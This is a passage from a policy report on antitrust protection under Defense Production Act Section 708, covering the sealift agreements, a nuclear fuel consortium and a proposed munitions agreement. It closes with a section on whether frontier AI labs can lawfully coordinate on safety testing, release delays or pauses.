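Cozen O'Connor linked the VTA's revival to a plan to enlarge the US-flag tanker fleet. When MARAD published its draft on 1 November 2019, Congress was considering a defence bill that would pay $6 million a year for each of ten tankers until fiscal year 2035. To qualify, each tanker would have to be enrolled in an emergency agreement, which in practice meant the VTA. The proposed payments became the Tanker Security Program.

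The firm also cited USTRANSCOM's need for assured access to tankers. That need had existed throughout the gap, so the payments better explain the timing.

The new text took three years, which was not typical, since the 2007 revision had taken just over 13 months. The Justice Department signed its finding on the new agreement on 21 September 2022 and published it on 6 October.

That agreement is due to expire in November 2027, less than a year away. A rewrite would miss the deadline even at the 2007 pace, although a simple extension could be much quicker. A lapse would cost operators more this time, because those in the Tanker Security Program must belong to the VTA to be paid.

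### Is renewal a real review?

The published findings give little sign that the Attorney General weighs the alternatives to an agreement afresh each time.

| Year | Agreement | How the finding appeared | Alternatives discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | VISA | One sentence in the agreement | None |
| 2014 | VISA | The same sentence, word for word | None |
| 2022 | VTA | Separate Justice Department notice | None |
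| 2024 | VISA | Separate notice that follows the 2022 one | None |

By the second finding, Congress had lengthened the term and the carriers had 17 years of experience with the agreement. The notice does not address whether the planning group had worked or whether all its powers were still necessary, questions an outsider might have expected the Attorney General to ask.

The sentence in the agreements is also poor evidence that a review took place. A month before the public meeting to develop the text, MARAD's 2007 tanker draft already stated that the Attorney General "has issued a finding". MARAD's 2019 draft included the same statement almost three years before the Justice Department signed the finding. The agency seems to have copied the sentence from one version to the next as standard wording.

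Other old wording remained. Under the 2007 draft, tanker operators had to prove that they had acted in good faith, a condition that Congress had removed from Section 708 in 1991. An operator might have lost a lawsuit by failing to meet that condition. MARAD had dropped it by 2019.

The best evidence of a serious review is in the tanker agreement. Under the 2019 draft, an operator claiming the antitrust defence had to show that it was developing or carrying out the agreement, had fully complied with the law and had followed the agreement's terms. The 2022 text also required the operator to show that the government had directed, overseen and approved the particular act. Operators had no reason to ask for a condition that made their defence harder to prove, so the request most likely came from the Justice Department or the FTC.

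The antitrust agencies may therefore look harder at a new agreement than at the extension of an old one. MARAD modified VISA when it came up for renewal two years after the tanker text, but the 2024 version has no equivalent condition. Officials may have seen no need to disturb an agreement that carriers already relied on. Or the process may have been rushed, as the two working days left in 2024 suggest, with little chance to rewrite anything.

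Renewal is not automatic, as the VTA's lapse shows. Nothing in the public record suggests that MARAD asked for an extension in 2013 and the Attorney General turned it down, so the lapse does not show that the antitrust agencies are willing to refuse one.

### The law behind the agreements

Most of the DPA is temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has reauthorised parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, and there have been at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025.

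Section 708 is one of four provisions exempt from the Act's expiry date, so its antitrust defence survived the 2025 lapse. Section 707, which protects companies that obey government orders, is also exempt. VISA and the VTA therefore depend on their own five-year terms, whatever Congress does about the rest of the Act.

This protection does not cover Title I of the DPA, which MARAD uses to allocate ships in Stage III of VISA. If the military had needed Stage III in October 2025, MARAD could not have relied on that power. Carriers would still have been bound by their contracts, and shipping law would have let the government requisition ships in a war or declared national emergency, but allocation would not have been available as an orderly step between the two. The DPA's definition of "national defense" is not protected either, which could give a plaintiff an argument during a lapse.

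#### What happened after 30 September 2026

After the 2025 lapse, Congress extended the DPA to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. The next extension came in a stopgap spending bill that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and became law the next day (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

The stopgap moved the DPA's expiry date to 11 December 2026, through Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text from early August. In the committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, staff describe the change as an extension for as long as the stopgap lasts. The House then took up the Senate's version, including the division containing the extensions, as an amendment to a bill on African trade (Congressional Record, *AGOA Extension Act*).

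The DPA therefore did not lapse on 30 September. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration later announced it would use DPA funding to increase fuel production. As of 5 December, Congress had six days left before the next deadline.

#### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), now before Congress, would provide a longer extension, to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026, but as of 13 August no senator had introduced a matching bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

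The Service's summary of the bill lists no change to Section 708, and the provisions now exempt from expiry would stay in effect. Two other changes could still affect voluntary agreements.

The first concerns Title I. The President can now use it whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence, if the goods are scarce and essential. H.R. 7688 would limit its use to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A military operation can count as a contingency under VISA without any such declaration. Under the bill, the military could therefore activate Stage III, but MARAD might have no power to allocate the ships until the President declared an emergency.

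The bill would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. Since a voluntary agreement must serve the national defence, this would give agreements like the 2020 one on medical supplies a firmer legal basis. It would make no obvious difference to the shipping agreements.

The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee of officials that coordinates the DPA. The subcommittee would study how technologies in six fields, including artificial intelligence, affect national defence and how industry and government could use them. The Service does not describe any power for it to sponsor agreements among companies.

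## Have the agreements been used, and did they work?

As far as the public record shows, the Defense Department has never activated VISA. Carriers moved huge amounts of military cargo to Iraq and Afghanistan voluntarily. According to *Maritime Security Program Impact Evaluation* (2009), which the consultancy Econometrica, Inc. wrote for MARAD, volunteers and chartered ships had always met the military's needs. USTRANSCOM and MARAD officials told GAO the same for its *Maritime Security* report (2018), and MARAD repeated it in 2022.

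The evidence on the tanker agreement is thinner. No record of an activation has turned up, nor has any official statement ruling one out. The military had no working tanker agreement for about ten years, until December 2023.

### How cargo reached Iraq and Afghanistan

The government first used its own ships for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, activating forty from the Ready Reserve Force, eight fast sealift ships and ten large ships that vehicles drive onto, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. Commercial carriers then did most of the resupply. Econometrica reports that between fiscal years 2002 and 2008, US carriers delivered 600,584 standard containers and 15.2 million tons of other dry cargo to ports in twelve countries in and around the Middle East.

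The military relied on scheduled commercial services far more than it had in the Gulf War of 1990–91, before VISA existed:

| Share of dry cargo | Gulf War, 1990–91 | Afghanistan and Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled US commercial services | 21% | 49.3% |
| Ships on charter to the Defense Department | 38% | 8.7% |
| Remainder, mainly government ships | 41% | 42% |

The remainder hardly changed, so scheduled services mostly replaced charters. The commercial share then rose to 68% in 2006 and above 80% after that. Econometrica partly credits VISA and the Maritime Security Program (MSP), but also notes that these wars became long resupply operations, which suit scheduled services.

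Nobody has published the share of cargo that VISA ships carried. USTRANSCOM's data identified companies rather than ships, and some of those companies also ran ships outside VISA. The closest figures are for American subsidiaries of foreign shipping groups, chiefly Maersk, APL and American Roll-On Roll-Off Carrier (ARC). With their international partners, they moved nearly all the containers by weight, and 78% of the vehicles and loose cargo. MARAD counted 78 VISA ships that carried military cargo for the Iraq war in scheduled service, and another 20 on charter to Military Sealift Command.

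The carriers had good commercial reasons to volunteer. The Defense Department's dry cargo earned US-flag ships $402 million in fiscal year 2000 and $879 million in 2007. The military also had reason to prefer volunteers, whose rates were lower than those it would have paid after activating VISA. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan therefore show that carriers will take well-paid military cargo on routes they can sail fairly safely, but not what they would do if the military ordered half their capacity out of commercial service during a war in the Pacific.

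### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had been about 130 ships a day, then fell sharply because crews feared Iranian attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strait of Hormuz in Brief* (2026).

No public record has turned up of VISA or the VTA being activated during the war. Twelve days after the war began, Reed told senators what VISA would provide "when activated" and did not say he had activated it. A large call-up would be hard to hide, since carriers would have to cancel sailings and tell their customers, but the military could have called on a few ships with little publicity.

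At the same hearing, Reed and the head of US forces in Europe said the war relied heavily on commercial transport, according to New Kerala's *Pentagon leaders defend global military deployments before Senate panel* (2026). By late April USTRANSCOM had rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel across more storage sites (DefenseScoop, 2026). In early May two American-flagged merchant ships crossed the strait under a new US effort to restore traffic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither DefenseScoop nor the Inquirer links these steps to VISA or the VTA.

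The government also waived the Jones Act, which normally bars foreign ships from carrying goods between US ports. In July the White House was considering extending the waivers because renewed fighting had raised concerns about energy prices and supplies, according to Reuters' *White House Weighs Jones Act Waiver Extension As Hormuz Conflict Reignites* (2026). Waivers could also free domestic tankers for military work, though Reuters did not give that as the reason.

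### How many ships would the military need?

| Estimate | Method | Ships needed | Ships available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cargo, 2000 (rechecked 2010 and 2013) | War scenarios, including several operations at once | About 55 commercial ships | 101 in VISA, April 2026 |
| Tankers, 2021 | Simulated fuel networks under attack | Classified | 12 in the study's assumptions |
| Tankers, 2022 | Not given | More than 85 | Fewer than 10 in international trade |

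#### Dry cargo

The figure of 55 ships comes from a Defense Department study of its wartime transport needs. It is the number of ships the military would need in addition to its own, its long-term charters and allied vessels. GAO reported that updates in 2010 and 2013 had confirmed the figure.

VISA now offers more than that. Stage III would bring in all 60 MSP ships and at least half of the 32 ships whose operators have no MSP ships, or about 76 ships if they were all the same size. But the estimate predates the 2018 defence strategy, which required planners to prepare for war with China or Russia. In such a war, an enemy could sink ships and damage ports. Congress ordered a new study for September 2018, but no public figure from it for commercial dry cargo ships has been found.

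Crews may run short before ships do. GAO reported that a MARAD working group had estimated a shortage of more than 1,800 mariners in a long war. The government expects off-duty crews from commercial ships to volunteer for its reserve fleet, so both fleets would draw on the same mariners. Enrolling more ships in VISA would not fix the shortage unless those ships also brought new mariners.

#### Tankers

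The Defense Department's *FY20 NDAA Fuel Tanker Study* (2021) is the most detailed public account of the gap. The study modelled how fuel would move in wars with China, Russia and North Korea, then simulated attacks on the ports, storage sites and ships. A Pacific war needed the most tankers because fuel would have to cross long distances between scattered islands, whereas Europe has deep ports, refineries and a pipeline network.

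The analysts counted eight ocean-going tankers on charter to Military Sealift Command. Another 34 suitable tankers worked between US ports, but the analysts assumed the military could use only four. Tankers supply about 65% of Florida's daily fuel, and taking many of them could have disrupted the economy. The analysts concluded that the fleet was too small, but the size of the shortfall is classified.

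Earlier studies had generally found enough tankers, partly because planners assumed that the government could requisition American-owned ships under foreign flags. MARAD later judged that assumption unreliable because the ships' owners are hard to trace and would probably fight requisition in court. The shortage therefore reflects a stricter count of usable ships as well as a more dangerous enemy.

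Foreign tankers could fill much, but not all, of the gap. Analysts who surveyed owners and studied seven years of commercial data found plenty of ships that allied and friendly countries could offer. But every foreign owner surveyed, and some American ones, had reservations about sailing where an enemy might attack. Foreign tankers also lack the equipment and trained crews to refuel Navy supply ships at sea.

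The situation has improved since then. Reed told senators that the whole US-flag tanker fleet had grown from 50 ships to 63, and that the number able to refuel Navy supply ships at sea had risen from 3 to 15, but he still expected fuel delivery shortfalls. If MARAD is right that 85 tankers are needed, even the whole fleet would be too small, and the 18 tankers in the VTA would cover about a fifth of the need. MARAD did not explain how it reached that figure, so it deserves less weight than the 2021 study.

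### What the Civil Reserve Air Fleet shows

The military has activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the closest comparison to VISA. Airlines pledge aircraft to the fleet by contract and get government business in return. The Transportation Institute, a maritime industry body, says VISA was modelled on it, and both have three stages.

The airline programme began in 1952, and the military first activated it almost 40 years later, when it called up Stages I and II for the Gulf War. It activated Stage I again in February 2003 for the invasion of Iraq, and in August 2021, when it called up 18 aircraft for the evacuation of Afghanistan. It has never activated Stage III.

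VISA has gone 29 years without an activation, which is not unusual for a standing pledge. The airlines' experience suggests that calling on members does not make them leave. In October 2024, three years after the last call-up, their programme had 29 carriers under contract, the most in its history, according to Reed.

The comparison is limited because an airline can return a plane to its usual route within days, whereas a ship may need weeks to return from a war zone. The 2021 call-up was also small, and a long war would be a much harder test for the 253 aircraft now in the programme. The airlines have shown that companies will honour a modest call-up, but neither industry has faced a call-up on the largest scale.

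### What the sealift agreements may have achieved

VISA and the VTA could help the military by supplying ships in an activation, preparing everyone involved in advance, and keeping more ships under the US flag.

#### Ships on call

As far as is known, the agreements have never been activated, so no carrier has been compelled to supply ships under them. They may still have encouraged carriers to volunteer, since volunteered capacity counts towards later obligations. But war cargo paid well, so the carriers might have volunteered anyway.

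The Gulf War is the best available comparison because the military then relied on temporary sealift agreements. The cargo arrived, but 23% of it travelled on foreign charters, compared with 3.4% in the later wars. GAO cites a USTRANSCOM commander's testimony that 7% of foreign-flag ships refused to enter war zones in 1990, while US-flag ships kept delivering. This is a good argument for having US-flag ships, but it does not show that carriers need a standing agreement to send them, since the US-flag ships of 1990 sailed without VISA.

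#### Plans and exercises

Carriers, unions and officials in the planning group told Econometrica that the partnership was very effective. They are not neutral, and outsiders cannot compare the plans with what happened later because the plans are classified.

A better sign is that carriers have solved hard logistics problems for the military. When the road route to Afghanistan through Pakistan became unreliable, MSP carriers devised an overland route from Baltic ports and another that combined sea and air transport. GAO took this example from a 2012 report by the National Defense Transportation Association, which brings together the military and its transport suppliers. The example shows the value of the carriers' networks, but the account does not credit the planning group.

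The association also runs a forum where military officials tell carriers what they expect to need. Some useful planning therefore happens outside VISA, but the forum could not cover classified war plans because it is public.

Exercises have tested the government's own ships more thoroughly than the carriers'. In a 2019 exercise, 23 of 28 government ships were ready on time, slightly below the 85% goal, according to gCaptain. It did not test whether commercial ships could supply forces in a long war. The VISA exercises in 2015 and 2021 moved no ships.

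#### Ships under the US flag

VISA's effect on the size of the fleet is the hardest to measure because carriers also receive reserved government cargo and yearly payments from the Maritime Security Program (MSP). In 2018 a ship cost about $6.2 million to $6.5 million a year more to run under the US flag than under a foreign one. The MSP paid $5 million of that. Operators had to cover the remaining $1.2 million to $1.5 million, mainly by carrying government cargo at higher rates.

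If the government had ended VISA but kept everything else, an operator would still have received the $5 million and could still have competed for military cargo, which a 1904 law reserves for US-flag ships. VISA's priority only helps decide which US-flag ship carries the cargo, so the advantage is small if most of the operator's rivals are also members.

VISA was in force throughout the 2000s and 2010s, yet the number of US-flag ships in international trade fell from more than 100 for most of the 2000s to 81. Professional Mariner's *MarAd* links the fall to the decline in war cargo. The volume of government cargo on US-flag ships fell by 36% between fiscal years 2012 and 2020, according to GAO's *Maritime Administration* (2022). VISA may have slowed the fleet's decline, but it could not make up for the lost cargo.

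Econometrica estimated that without the payments, perhaps 30 of the 60 MSP ships would have left the US flag. The experts it interviewed agreed that almost none would stay if reserved cargo disappeared as well. The estimate was an informed guess based largely on interviews, some of them with companies that received the payments. Econometrica did not separately estimate the effect of VISA.

The same problem arises with individual companies. Eric Ebeling, the head of ARC, told Congress that his company had moved seven large vehicle ships to the US flag since 2016 (Ebeling, in *Statement of Eric P. Ebeling*). ARC belonged to both VISA and the MSP, so the seven ships cannot be credited to VISA alone. For tankers, the agreement and the payments both returned after 2021, and most of the tankers in the VTA receive the payments. The payments are more likely than the agreement to have caused most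 of the growth.

### What it costs, and who benefits

Critics see the whole system as protection for a favoured industry. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that presidents of both parties now use the DPA to subsidise chosen industries in the name of defence (Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*). Arguments about cost mostly concern the yearly payments and reserved cargo rather than VISA itself.

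GAO found that reserving cargo raised federal shipping costs by $578 million a year between 1989 and 1993, and the Defense Department paid about $350 million of that. Reserving cargo also raised the cost of shipping food aid by 23%, or $107 million, between April 2011 and September 2014. Officials at the US Agency for International Development told GAO that every extra $40 million in shipping costs meant a million fewer people received food. Neither MARAD nor USTRANSCOM tracks the total cost.

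Some of that money supports ships that MARAD has marked as having limited military use. In fiscal year 2016, these ships carried 57% of the food aid on US-flag vessels. Defenders answer that the ships employ American mariners who could crew the reserve fleet, which matters if crews are the main constraint on sealift. Paying for mariners directly might be cheaper, but GAO's figures do not show whether it would be.

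Defenders mainly argue that buying an equivalent fleet would cost far more. A 2006 study for the National Defense Transportation Association estimated that replacing the MSP's container and vehicle ships would cost $13 billion, or about $865 million a year over 30 years. The programme cost $156 million in 2008. The same study estimated that copying the carriers' ports, trucks and other networks would cost $52 billion.

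These figures overstate the saving. The military would not have to buy every ship or copy every terminal, because it could hire many of them. The yearly payment also buys only a promise of access, and the military pays freight on top. Econometrica compared the programme's cost of about $8,125 per ship per day with an average charter rate of $32,619, but a charter gives the military the use of the whole ship. Even at face value, the charter rate is about four times the programme's cost, not the "orders of magnitude" that Econometrica claimed.

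Critics can also object that much of the money goes to American subsidiaries of foreign groups. In October 2008 these subsidiaries operated 45 of the 59 ships in the MSP. Econometrica answered that the parent groups had the capital to build worldwide networks, which the military wanted as much as the ships. That is a reasonable defence of paying for access, but it weakens the claim that the programme preserves an independent American shipping industry.

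VISA alone is easier to justify, because it adds little to these costs beyond officials' time and some risk that carriers will misuse what they learn. In return, the military has contracts and plans ready for a war that volunteer carriers could not supply. That seems worthwhile even after 29 years without an activation, if the antitrust agencies are actually monitoring the meetings.

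## Which other standing agreements has the government formed under the same law since 2025?

The Trump administration has turned to Section 708 for two industries outside shipping. The Department of Energy has an approved agreement with nuclear fuel companies, and its consortium had more than 90 members by April 2026. The Pentagon wants a similar agreement with munitions suppliers, but so far it has only the presidential finding that allows it to begin forming one.

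### The nuclear fuel consortium

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, which directed the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies. The Department of Energy argues on its project page that the United States has too little domestic nuclear fuel to meet expected demand. Some of that demand comes from data centres for artificial intelligence, according to the press release announcing the consortium's goals (Department of Energy, 2026).

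Uranium passes through several industries before it reaches a reactor. Mining and milling companies extract it from ore, conversion plants turn it into a gas, and enrichment plants raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Other plants turn the gas back into a solid and make fuel from it. Recycling companies hope to recover usable material from spent fuel. An enrichment company has little reason to expand unless someone will supply more gas, and a conversion plant has little reason to produce more gas unless someone will enrich it. Companies can solve some of this through ordinary contracts, but planning the whole chain requires direct competitors to discuss how much each intends to produce.

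Any American company that supplies or buys nuclear fuel can ask to join, even if its ultimate owner is foreign. Universities and think tanks can attend only as observers. Members pay their own costs and receive no money for taking part, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE DPA Consortium FAQ* (2025). The companies that signed include the uranium producer Cameco, the enrichment company Centrus Energy, the reactor developers Oklo and NuScale Power, and the reactor owners Constellation Energy and Vistra, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance*.

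In the same FAQ, someone asked whether one purpose was to "price share within the consortium for market development". Officials did not rule it out, replying that Section 708 permits some information sharing where the executive order's purposes require it, and they advised companies to get their own lawyers. Someone else asked whether the real goal was group procurement, and officials only restated the order's goal.

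Both questions matter for competition because suppliers that share prices can raise them, and utilities that buy together can lower them. The consortium includes buyers and sellers, so each side can object if the other goes too far, but the households that pay for the electricity are not members.

### What a plan of action adds

The consortium's voluntary agreement sets the general rules, including who may join and how meetings work. Each committee sets out what the members will do in a plan of action, a separate document that needs its own approval from the Attorney General.

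Suppose three enrichment companies are each considering building a plant, but expected demand would keep only two plants busy. Once the voluntary agreement is in force, they can meet with officials to draft a plan of action. The plan might have each company report its intended capacity to the Energy Department, which would add up the figures and publish the total. The antitrust defence would cover the drafting, but the companies could not safely start reporting under the plan until the Attorney General had approved it. If they privately agreed that one would not build, they would have no defence, because the plan did not provide for such an agreement.

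VISA's Carrier Coordination Agreements likewise need their own approval.

The Justice Department approved the consortium's documents in two rounds. Gail Slater, then head of its Antitrust Division, made the finding on the original agreement on 12 December 2025, and the Federal Register published it a week later. The Energy Department then revised the agreement and grouped the stages of the fuel cycle under three plans of action. Slater's acting successor, Omeed Assefi, approved the revised agreement and the plans on 17 April 2026. The notice on the plans, in the Federal Register (2026), lists the committees:

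- Material Sufficiency covers mining and milling, conversion, and enrichment.
- Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization covers fuel fabrication and deconversion, recycling and reprocessing, and reactors.
- Human Mobilization covers the workforce, the supply chain, and economics and finance.

The economics and finance group probably comes closest to dealing with prices. The notice does not describe in detail what any of the groups may discuss, so an outsider cannot tell what the limits are.

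These findings are as thin as the ones for shipping, and none names an alternative that the Justice Department considered. The drafter also seems to have confused the voluntary agreement with a plan of action, because the notices approving the agreement quote the Attorney General's test for a plan of action.

Members get the same limited defence as carriers, not the "direct antitrust immunity" that Advisor Perspectives describes. The Justice Department's approval does not change those limits, according to *DOJ Antitrust Approval of DOE Defense Production Act Consortium Agreements*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe.

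### Safeguards and closed meetings

The Energy Department wrote its own procedures for the consortium in an August 2025 interim rule, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), while the shipping agreements use FEMA's 1981 regulations. The consortium's documents have the same renewable five-year term as the shipping agreements, according to the rule's text in the eCFR.

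PolicyRisk's *DOE Eases Up on Nuclear Pact Paperwork for Emergencies* (2025) summarises several safeguards in the draft agreement of November 2025. Officials would generally keep companies from giving competitively sensitive information directly to one another, and would combine and anonymise data where feasible. Members would have to keep records for five years, as carriers must. When a company left, officials would ask it to delete or lock away its rivals' sensitive data. The tanker agreement has similar limits on sharing data.

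The draft also required members to attend at least 75% of scheduled meetings or risk suspension or removal. The mining and milling group met five times in March 2026, so its members would have had to attend four. VISA's planning group seems less strict about attendance, with 18 of its 52 carriers present in August 2007. The attendance rule should discourage companies from joining just to collect information, but small companies will find it harder to meet.

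Nuclear companies also meet far more often than carriers do. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements* (2026) lists at least 25 online committee meetings in March 2026, most an hour or less, and a longer steering committee session. The public record shows nine meetings of VISA's planning group in 22 years.

All of the March meetings were closed, and the notice appeared on 9 April. Only three had taken place within the previous ten days, the limit for closed meetings under FEMA's regulations. FEMA took a week to publish notice of two meetings held in September 2021 under its COVID-19 medical supply agreement (FEMA, 2021). The Energy Department cites its own rule in the notice and may not regard FEMA's limit as binding. Its next notice was more timely, since six of the 13 meetings listed were still to come when an official signed it on 13 May,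 according to the department's published text.

Officials closed most of the sealift meetings to protect classified information, but they closed the nuclear meetings because members were likely to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That reason should worry antitrust lawyers, because antitrust law tries to prevent competitors from sharing such information. Officials may be relying on the safeguards to keep the most sensitive figures out of the meetings, but that would weaken the reason for closing every meeting.

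The Department of Justice has promised to lead the monitoring, together with the FTC and the Energy Department. This is a clearer public commitment than it has made for VISA. Most weeks have several meetings, so keeping the promise would take a good deal of staff time.

Outsiders had little chance to comment. The Energy Department held a one-hour public meeting in October 2025, then published the draft agreement on Monday 17 November and asked for comments by the following Monday. Nuclear News pointed out the "short deadline" in *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements* (2025), but the article appeared on the Friday, so anyone who learned of the draft from it had one working day left to comment.

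Rejected applicants also have a complaint, because officials did not describe an appeal when asked in the FAQ how a company could question its rejection. They replied that they were reviewing each request carefully. The omission matters if members learn things about future demand that an excluded competitor cannot.

### The Pentagon's plan for munitions suppliers

In a memorandum of 11 June 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 17 June, President Trump made the finding required by Section 708 that a direct threat may exist. He found that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts that take a long time to obtain "may impair" the country's ability to make munitions, missiles and equipment. He then delegated to the Secretary of Defense his power to make voluntary agreements.

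The memorandum therefore completed only the first two of the five steps that Section 708 requires. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that the memorandum did not explain how the agreements would go beyond the administration's existing dealings with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX.

Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official who wants suppliers to be able to "essentially collude" on shared problems, listed electronics, materials, rocket motors and ammonium perchlorate (the oxidiser in solid rocket fuel) as subjects for discussion, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). He also told reporters that the companies might discuss their workforces and how the Pentagon certifies new products, Roque reported.

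His main example was solid rocket motors, which propel many missiles. The Pentagon had long worried that too few companies made them, but now 10 to 12 companies wanted to. Cadenazzi wanted to put them all in one room and ask how he should approach the market.

That meeting would worry an antitrust lawyer. If the market can support only five or six makers, the companies in the room have an interest in deciding who they will be, and the established ones in keeping newcomers out. The Pentagon buys most of the motors, so any loss of competition would hurt it, and it has good reason to stop the companies from dividing the market. But Roque reports that the administration had invested $1 billion in the rocket motor business of L3Harris, one of the competitors. An official chairing the meeting would have to treat L3Harris's rivals fairly while the government had a large stake in L3Harris's success.

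As of 5 December 2026, nearly six months after the memorandum, the Pentagon appears to have published no draft agreement, list of members or meeting notice. It may be drafting an agreement in private, although the statute requires a Federal Register notice before meetings to develop one.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has dealt with suppliers one at a time. In August it gave defence companies 21 days to propose ways of producing weapons faster, but by 21 September it had not disclosed their proposals, according to *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon, BAE sign deal for up to 25,000 precision-guided munition kits* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon signed a framework agreement with BAE Systems for up to 25,000 guidance kits a year. A deal between the government and a single company involves no agreement among competitors,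 so it does not need the Section 708 defence.

These separate talks make a joint agreement harder to justify under the Attorney General's test of necessity, because asking each company privately is an obvious alternative. If two missile makers each promised to double their output while counting on the same supplier of ammonium perchlorate, officials could spot the conflict by comparing the two replies, without showing either company the other's plans. A joint meeting would be more useful if the companies had to change their plans together to solve the problem, for example by agreeing on a common specification that a second supplier could meet.

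### How they compare with the shipping agreements

| | Sealift agreements | Nuclear fuel consortium | Munitions plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Maritime Administration | Department of Energy | Defense Department |
| Threat | A war that needs more ships than the military has | Too little domestic nuclear fuel | Slow production and fragile supply chains |
| What members may discuss | Spare capacity and plans for moving military cargo | Fuel capacity, workforce, supply chain and finance | Proposed: materials, electronics, workforce and certification |
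| What members promise | Ships, backed by contracts | Whatever the plans of action require | Nothing yet |
| Main safeguards | Officials chair meetings; no talks on military contracts | Officials chair meetings and combine sensitive data where feasible | Attorney General's approval, still to come |
| Time to set up | VISA 2½ years, current VTA 3 years, from first draft | 7 months from executive order to first approval, 11 to approved plans | No public agreement 6 months after the finding |

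The sealift agreements have the advantage that it is easy to check whether a carrier has supplied the ships it promised. The nuclear consortium's goals for 2033, by contrast, include a secure domestic fuel supply and faster deployment of advanced reactors, and if the country missed them, nobody could say which member was responsible.

### How broadly does the government now read "direct threat"?

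The government did not have to point to an imminent attack in either of the new cases. The Energy Department's justification is that "energy security is national security" and that the President had declared a national energy emergency. This has some basis in the DPA, whose definition of national defence includes energy production. Still, the threat is mainly that civilian power plants will run short of American-made fuel in the years ahead.

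Munitions are much closer to the original purpose of the law. But President Trump named slow factories as the danger and did not mention Iran. Cadenazzi began work on the idea in September 2025, about five months before the war with Iran started. He also wanted agreements with other industries, such as tyre makers. The June finding concerns the munitions industry, so the Pentagon would have to argue that tyres count as equipment for the national defence or ask the President for another finding.

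On this reading, a capacity shortage in almost any industry that the armed forces or the power grid depends on could qualify. Nobody outside the executive branch has to agree, so the effective limit is the Attorney General's test of necessity. Both cases come from the same administration, and a later one could be more cautious.

### How quickly can the government set one up?

The government approved the nuclear consortium's agreement in about seven months without a crisis on the scale of a pandemic, compared with about five months for the COVID-19 medical supply agreement. The executive order helped by telling the Energy Department to coordinate with the Attorney General and the FTC chair from the start. The department also saved time on public scrutiny, as the Justice Department approved the first version 18 days after comments closed. The Justice Department approved a revised version only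 four months later, which suggests that the first was not quite ready.

The Pentagon has been slower, despite the urgency of a war. Cadenazzi said it took nine months to reach the June memorandum, so by December the project had run for more than a year without a public agreement. He wants the agreements to be "an enduring capability". Approval is only the first step, though. Members of the nuclear consortium could begin drafting plans once their agreement took effect, but had to wait another four months for permission to carry them out.

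## What do AI companies want to coordinate on, and what antitrust protection have they sought?

Some AI companies want to plan together so that they can train or release models more slowly. This is much harder to defend under antitrust law than the joint planning that nuclear fuel companies and munitions makers want, which is meant to increase production. The AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for protection, but no exemption appears to have become law by 5 December 2026.

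These companies develop "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems. Each fears that if it spends extra months testing a model, it will lose customers to a rival that doesn't. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that labs could avoid this race to the bottom by working together on safety.

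### Four kinds of cooperation

Suppose three labs are each about to release a model, and one discovers that its model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. That lab could cooperate with the other two in four ways.

| Cooperation | In this example | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing findings | The lab tells the others what its model could do and how it fixed the problem | Low, if it leaves out prices and release plans |
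| Common tests | All three test their models for the same ability in the same way | Low for an open standard, higher if a failed test bars a release |
| Joint delay of a release | All three hold back finished models for 60 days | High |
| Coordinated pause in training | All three stop developing similar models until they find a fix | High, possibly illegal per se |

Company lawyers worry about even low-risk kinds of coordination. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the law is not clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation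 (training a new model on the outputs of a rival's) and had not discussed how to counter it.

Most of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article discloses that its writers drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend. They also concede that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. A company that does not want to help its rivals could use antitrust law as an excuse.

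OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, using only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared that including unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. They also had an obvious commercial reason not to show each other new products.

A joint delay affects customers immediately, because the product is ready. Just Security cites an executive order that asks developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but none would want to wait while the others sold their models. An agreement would assure each company that no rival would release first, which is the kind of assurance antitrust law exists to prevent.

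### Why an effective pause looks like a cartel

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed design for a coordinated pause in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls it the most developed proposal of its kind. It works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
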